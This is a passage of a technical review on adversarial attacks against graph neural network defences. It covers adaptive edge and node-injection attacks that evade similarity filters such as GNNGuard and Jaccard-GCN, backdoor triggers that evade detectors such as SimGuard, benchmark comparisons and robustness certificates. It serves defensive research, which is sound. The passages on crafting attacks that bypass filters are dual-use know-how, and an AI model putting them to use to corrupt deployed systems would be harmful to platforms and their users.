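In 2022, Mujkanovic and colleagues surveyed 49 published defences and found that almost none of the papers included tests against adaptive attacks. Before running any experiments, they picked seven defences of different kinds, usually the most cited of each kind. Three of the seven are filters or closely related methods: Jaccard-GCN, GNNGuard and Pro-GNN, which learns the link weights together with the network.

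The attackers in these tests knew the model, its parameters, the data and the defence, but could change only edges. The tests covered evasion and poisoning attacks on Cora-ML and CiteSeer, against both single nodes and the whole test set. Mujkanovic and colleagues tuned the defences and the undefended GCN for robustness, so that poor settings would not disadvantage any of them.

For attacks on the whole test set, they measured robustness by the area between two accuracies:

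$$\mathrm{RAUC} = \int_0^{b_0} \big(c(b) - a_{\text{MLP}}\big)\, db$$

Here $c(b)$ is the model's accuracy after the strongest attack with budget $b$, and $a_{\text{MLP}}$ is the accuracy of an MLP, which ignores the edges. The integral stops at $b_0$, the budget at which the two are equal, because discarding the graph would be better beyond that point. The published scores also rescale this area so that perfect accuracy gives 100%. Suppose a model's accuracy falls in a straight line from 84% to the MLP's 60% as the budget grows to 10% of the edges. If a better attack lowers accuracy to 60% with a budget of 6%, also in a straight line, the area shrinks by 40%.

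The experiments found an average drop of 40% when adaptive attacks replaced attacks designed for a plain GCN. The drop was statistically significant in 85% of cases. Almost half of the defences did worse than the undefended GCN, and most of the others did about as well. One of the seven defences, SVD-GCN, simplifies the adjacency matrix before training. Its accuracy fell to 9% in one setting.

Mujkanovic and colleagues credit only two of seven defences with keeping an advantage in some settings. The two are GRAND, which trains on randomly altered features, and Soft-Median-GDC, which replaces the mean with a softened median. The other five include Jaccard-GCN, GNNGuard and Pro-GNN.

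The comparison with the GCN may even be biased in the defences' favour. Any attack gives only an upper limit on robustness, since a better one could do more damage. Researchers have spent years designing attacks on GCNs, so the GCN's limit is probably closer to its true robustness than the defences' limits are to theirs.

Attacks on Jaccard-GCN had to pick node pairs with some features in common, but the share of same-class pairs was the same as in attacks on an undefended GCN, so the filter had not made cross-class edges any harder to use. GNNGuard had more effect, as attacks on it connected nodes with very similar features, included more same-class pairs and relied more on deleting edges. As in the example with two genuine neighbours, deletion becomes relatively more useful once a filter blocks the most harmful additions.

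The difficulty of an attack depends on the effort needed to develop it as well as the number of edges it changes. A first working attack on Jaccard-GCN took about half an hour to develop, while one on SVD-GCN took about three days. Attacking Pro-GNN required a combination of several adjustments, so its complexity made the work harder.

Both graphs in these tests are small citation networks. Mujkanovic and colleagues tested a filter based on cosine similarity on the much larger ogbn-arxiv, in a single run. It offered some protection against an attack designed for a GCN, but did slightly worse than the GCN against an adaptive attack.

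### Injected nodes that resemble their targets

An attacker who can only add edges has to find existing nodes that the filter accepts, while one who can create nodes can choose features for them that the filter accepts. *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability* (2022) measures how much difference this makes.

For a simplified linear network, the paper proves that injecting nodes can do at least as much damage as changing edges, with an equal or smaller budget. But optimising the new nodes' features for damage alone makes the nodes less and less similar to their targets, so a similarity filter easily detects them. The improved attack therefore optimises for similarity as well as damage.

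The attacker in these tests knows less than the one in Mujkanovic and colleagues' study. The attacker acts after training, has no access to the defended model's design or parameters, and assumes only that a defence may look for dissimilar neighbours.

The table shows the accuracy, in per cent, of the best similarity-based defence. These defences include GNNGuard and two faster variants of the same idea. Each range covers five attacks on the whole test set.

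| Graph | No attack | Injection for damage alone | Injection that preserves similarity | MLP without edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 85.7 | 83.1–83.6 | 42.2–57.0 | 61.8 |
| CiteSeer | 74.9 | 74.7–74.8 | 60.9–70.2 | 65.6 |
| Computers (products) | 93.2 | 84.9–88.3 | 74.8–80.9 | 84.1 |
| ogbn-arxiv | 70.8 | 64.5–68.5 | 45.6–59.3 | 52.5 |

On Cora, the filters lose only about two points under ordinary injection. When the injected nodes resemble their targets, all five attacks push the best filter below the MLP on both Cora and Computers. On CiteSeer and ogbn-arxiv, whether this happens depends on the attack.

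These results are strong evidence against premise 3 for fixed similarity measures, because the attacker needed to know only the general idea of the filter. But the more weight the attack gives to similarity, the less damage it does to networks without a filter.

Filters also did better when combined with layer normalisation, which rescales each node's vector, and adversarial training, which trains the network on deliberately altered inputs. The best of these combinations kept between 75.3% and 79.5% accuracy on Cora under the similarity-preserving attacks, well above the MLP's accuracy.

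### A benchmark that favours GNNGuard

The 2026 benchmark by Ngo and colleagues, which involved about 453,000 training runs, seems to contradict this. GNNGuard was the best defence on homophilous graphs. With a budget of one edge, seven attacks made it misclassify an average of 5.01% of targets under evasion and 5.92% under poisoning, compared with 27.6% and 29.9% for an undefended GCN, calculated from the same tables.

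Mujkanovic and colleagues looked for the most damage that an attacker with full knowledge could do, whereas Ngo and colleagues assumed that neither side knows the other's model or strategy. Ngo and colleagues also explicitly excluded attacks designed to bypass each defence's core mechanism, so their result shows that GNNGuard works well against existing attacks but doesn't establish that it would stop one designed for it.

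The benchmark's results suggest that its attacks were poorly suited to the defended networks. A simple attack that chooses edges by degree and features, without optimisation, was the most effective in 19 of the 45 evasion settings with a defence. Against GNNGuard on PubMed, it caused errors on 6.5% of targets, while none of the six optimised attacks exceeded 4.3%. The optimised attacks were far stronger against the plain GCN on PubMed, but apparently lost their advantage because they had not been optimised against the defended model.

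Ngo and colleagues included an adaptive version of one attack, PR-BCD, and found only marginal differences from the ordinary version. This is only weak evidence that adaptation doesn't matter, because attacks of this kind follow the gradient of the model's error, and a hard threshold gives no gradient for the edges it removes. An attack can therefore fail even though harmful edges exist. Mujkanovic and colleagues faced this problem when they tested GNNGuard.

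Misclassification also increased with the number of edges the attacker could change. For the three defended networks that Ngo and colleagues tested on homophilous graphs, the average rose from 20% with one changed edge to 41% with five.

The benchmark result is the better guide for a private system whose opponents use ready-made attacks and get little feedback. Adaptive tests matter more for a platform that uses a published filter, or where fraudsters can keep opening accounts and see which ones stay open, because a good benchmark score then holds only until the attackers adjust to the filter. For accidental errors, such as false facts in an automatically extracted graph, an adaptive test is needlessly strict because the errors do not change in response to the filter.

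### Does it help to learn the measure?

Anyone can calculate a cosine similarity, but a learned measure has parameters that its owner can keep secret. An attacker who doesn't know the parameters cannot be sure which neighbours will score well.

Keeping the filter secret offers some protection, though not much. Mujkanovic and colleagues tested the attacks they had built for each model on all the others. In 15 of 16 cases, the attack built for a model damaged it most, so knowing the exact defence helped the attacker. But many defences were also vulnerable to attacks built for other models, especially Pro-GNN. An attacker who can train a similar filter on similar data may not need the original.

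Pro-GNN also illustrates how randomness can look like robustness. Some poisoning attacks worked only if the victim's training used the same random seed as the copy used to design the attack. Designing the attack on several copies largely removed this protection.

A learned measure also creates new weaknesses. An attacker can influence its parameters through the training data, for instance by poisoning the labels used to train a filter like CARE-GNN's, or by adding false links when the filter learns to predict links. Cosine similarity between the original features has no parameters to corrupt. Gradient-based training also requires computing how small changes affect a filter's scores, and an attacker with access to the model can use the same information.

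Few learned filters have been tested against an attack designed for them. The table lists the attacks used to test each defence, either in its own paper or, for GNNGuard and Pro-GNN, by Mujkanovic and colleagues.

| Filter | What it learns from | Attacks used in testing |
|---|---|---|
| GNNGuard (learned vectors, fixed formula) | task loss | adaptive, by outside researchers |
| Pro-GNN | task loss and assumed properties of clean graphs | adaptive, by outside researchers |
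| GPR-GAE | random damage to a clean graph | adaptive, evasion only |
| SimGuard | suspected backdoor triggers | adaptive |
| RGDM | reconstruction of the attacked graph | adaptive |
| GPromptShield | simulated attacks and a few labels | built for four other defences |
| LLM4RGNN | a language model's ratings | Metattack, DICE and others not built for it |
| LAGCN | node labels | random cross-class edges |
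| CARE-GNN, PC-GNN, RioGNN | node labels | none; recorded fraud |

The biggest gap in the evidence is for label-trained fraud filters such as CARE-GNN, which is not among the 49 defences in the 2022 survey. The fraudsters in the Yelp data may have adapted to Yelp's own system, but they were not responding to the new filter being tested. Good results on this data are therefore little guide to what fraudsters would do after a platform started using that filter.

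Of the filters in the table, GPR-GAE has the most encouraging result under adaptive attack, roughly doubling a GCN's accuracy on Cora against an attacker who knew its parameters. But Lee and Park were testing their own method, and outside researchers might find a stronger attack.

### SimGuard and excessive similarity

In a backdoor attack, the attacker attaches a small group of nodes, called a trigger, to some training nodes and gives those training nodes a chosen label. The network learns to associate the trigger with that label. After training, it assigns the label to any node with a trigger attached but classifies other nodes normally.

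*Boosting Graph Robustness Against Backdoor Attacks* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that the triggers from three leading attacks were unusually similar to each other. In two of the attacks, nearly all triggers on Cora had practically the same features. Triggers from the third attack, UGBA, varied more because UGBA makes each one resemble the node it attaches to, but they were still more alike than ordinary nodes.

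UGBA is another attack that takes similarity into account. On Cora, GNNGuard reduced the success rate of an older attack, GTA, from 100% to 12%, but UGBA's success rate stayed at 100%.

SimGuard, Liu and colleagues' defence, treats excessive similarity as the warning sign. It first groups nodes with nearly identical features and flags groups whose members also have almost the same degree. To find less obvious triggers, it selects a set of nodes that are probably clean and computes each node's average distance from them:

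$$G(x) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{\|x - y_i\|_1}{\|x\|_1 + \|y_i\|_1}$$

Here $y_1$ to $y_m$ are the features of the clean nodes, and $\|\cdot\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. SimGuard sorts the scores, finds the largest gap between consecutive scores and flags every node above it. Some gap is always the largest, so this step flags at least one node even in a graph without triggers. SimGuard then trains a detector on the flagged and clean nodes and can apply it to new graphs.

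The attack success rate on Cora fell to 5.8% for both GTA and UGBA. Liu and colleagues attribute the remaining 5.8% to nodes that a clean network would also assign to the attacker's chosen class.

SimGuard, like the Jaccard defence, relies on a regularity in existing attacks. Mujkanovic and colleagues identify this as a common weakness of defences, because an attacker who knows the regularity can avoid it. Liu and colleagues therefore tested SimGuard against an attack that penalises similarity between triggers, using three penalty strengths on each of three graphs. SimGuard kept the attack's success rate at 5.7% or lower in eight of the nine cases.

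In the ninth case, a medium penalty on Cora, the attack's success rate after the defence was 81.8%, but the same row of results gives a recovery rate of 94.8%. The recovery rate is meant to show how many attacked nodes return to their state before the attack, so the two figures can hardly both be right. If the success rate is not a misprint, the adaptive attack worked in one case out of nine.

Even the eight successes leave room for doubt. On PubMed, the penalty hardly affected either the attack's success without a defence or SimGuard's ability to detect it. Liu and colleagues conclude that excessive similarity is hard to avoid, but this penalty may have done little to change the triggers, in which case a better-designed attack might still succeed.

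### Adaptive tests in 2026

Song and colleagues report results for GPromptShield under adaptive attacks, but they used altered graphs that Mujkanovic and colleagues published in 2022. Those graphs were adapted to SVD-GCN, GRAND, GNNGuard and Jaccard-GCN, not to GPromptShield.

Mujkanovic and colleagues offer their collection of graphs as a minimum test. A defence that fails on any of the graphs is not robust, but one that passes on all of them may still be vulnerable. Their example is SVD-GCN, which would partly pass if the collection left out the graphs made for it, even though an attack designed for it breaks it completely.

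Song and colleagues used only five labelled nodes per class. With one of their two pre-trained networks, the version of their method that corrects suspicious nodes reached 45.6% to 57.3% accuracy on the altered graphs. A second version, which takes extra training labels from an MLP's confident predictions, reached 63.2% to 66.2%. It may have done better because changes to the edges cannot affect the MLP's predictions.

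*RGDM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead learns an edge filter while training a generator of artificial labelled nodes. The filter makes a yes-or-no decision for each edge, so the generator is less likely to copy false links. The model then adds the artificial nodes and their links to the attacked graph, but the original false links remain. On CiteSeer, adding 785 artificial edges lowered the ratio of altered edges to graph size from 25% to about 20.6%.

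Wang and colleagues report that RGDM improved modestly but consistently on a strong existing defence in their tests, including adaptive ones. RGDM leaves the false links in place, so this result is not evidence that removing neighbours works against an attacker who knows the filter.

### Attacks through text and other features

Mujkanovic and colleagues' attacks changed only edges. Only one of their seven defences, SVD-GCN, also tries to protect against altered features, and in preliminary tests it was hardly more robust to them than a plain GCN, even when the attack was not adapted to it. An MLP is immune to false links but not to false features, so for tests of feature attacks Mujkanovic and colleagues suggest using label propagation as the baseline instead of an MLP. Label propagation predicts a node's label from the known labels around it and ignores features.

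This matters for networks that use a language model to turn text into features. These networks lost less accuracy than a plain GCN when Zhang, Wang and colleagues attacked them with Metattack, but that attack changed the links and was not designed to exploit the language model. Fraudsters write their own reviews and profiles, so they can change the text too. If the language model is public, they can also check how similar the features of their text will be to those of other texts.

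Using a language model to judge links directly has a similar weakness. LLM4RGNN held up well when text was randomly replaced, but random text is unlikely to make a false link look relevant. LLM4RGNN also missed many false links on PubMed, where papers from different classes are often closely related. An attacker who knew this could target such pairs without writing any misleading text.

### What a certificate would add

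Testing a defence against attacks can show that it fails but not that it is robust, because a better attack may exist. A certificate is a mathematical proof that no attack within a given budget can change a prediction. If the strongest known attack within that budget lowers a model's accuracy to 60%, and certificates cover correct predictions for 35% of the nodes, the model's accuracy under the worst possible attack lies between 35% and 60%. Better attacks or better proofs can narrow this range.

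The example with the filter at −0.4 is simple enough to certify. The node and its two genuine neighbours add up to 3. Each deletion lowers the sum by 1, each false neighbour the filter accepts lowers it by at most 0.4, and the attacker can delete only two neighbours. Four changes therefore leave at least 3 − 2 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.2, so no attack with a budget of four can flip the prediction. Five changes can flip it, as shown earlier, so four is the largest budget that can be certified in this example. If the attacker can only add links, the certificate covers seven changes.

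Real networks are harder to certify. In a network with several layers, one new edge can change many nodes' vectors, which changes the filter's scores for other edges. Poisoning also changes the weights, so a proof has to cover training. *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability* includes a certificate for a similarity filter, but only for one specific case of node injection. Wang and colleagues prove an error bound for a simple linear model that uses RGDM's internal vectors, but they state that the bound does not guarantee that the final network is robust.

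A certificate also covers only certain kinds of change. One for a limited number of edge changes doesn't protect against altered text, and one for evasion doesn't protect against poisoning. A certificate doesn't guarantee that the protected prediction is correct, either. *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* found that added edges can change a node's correct label, in which case a certificate could guarantee that the model keeps a prediction that is no longer correct.
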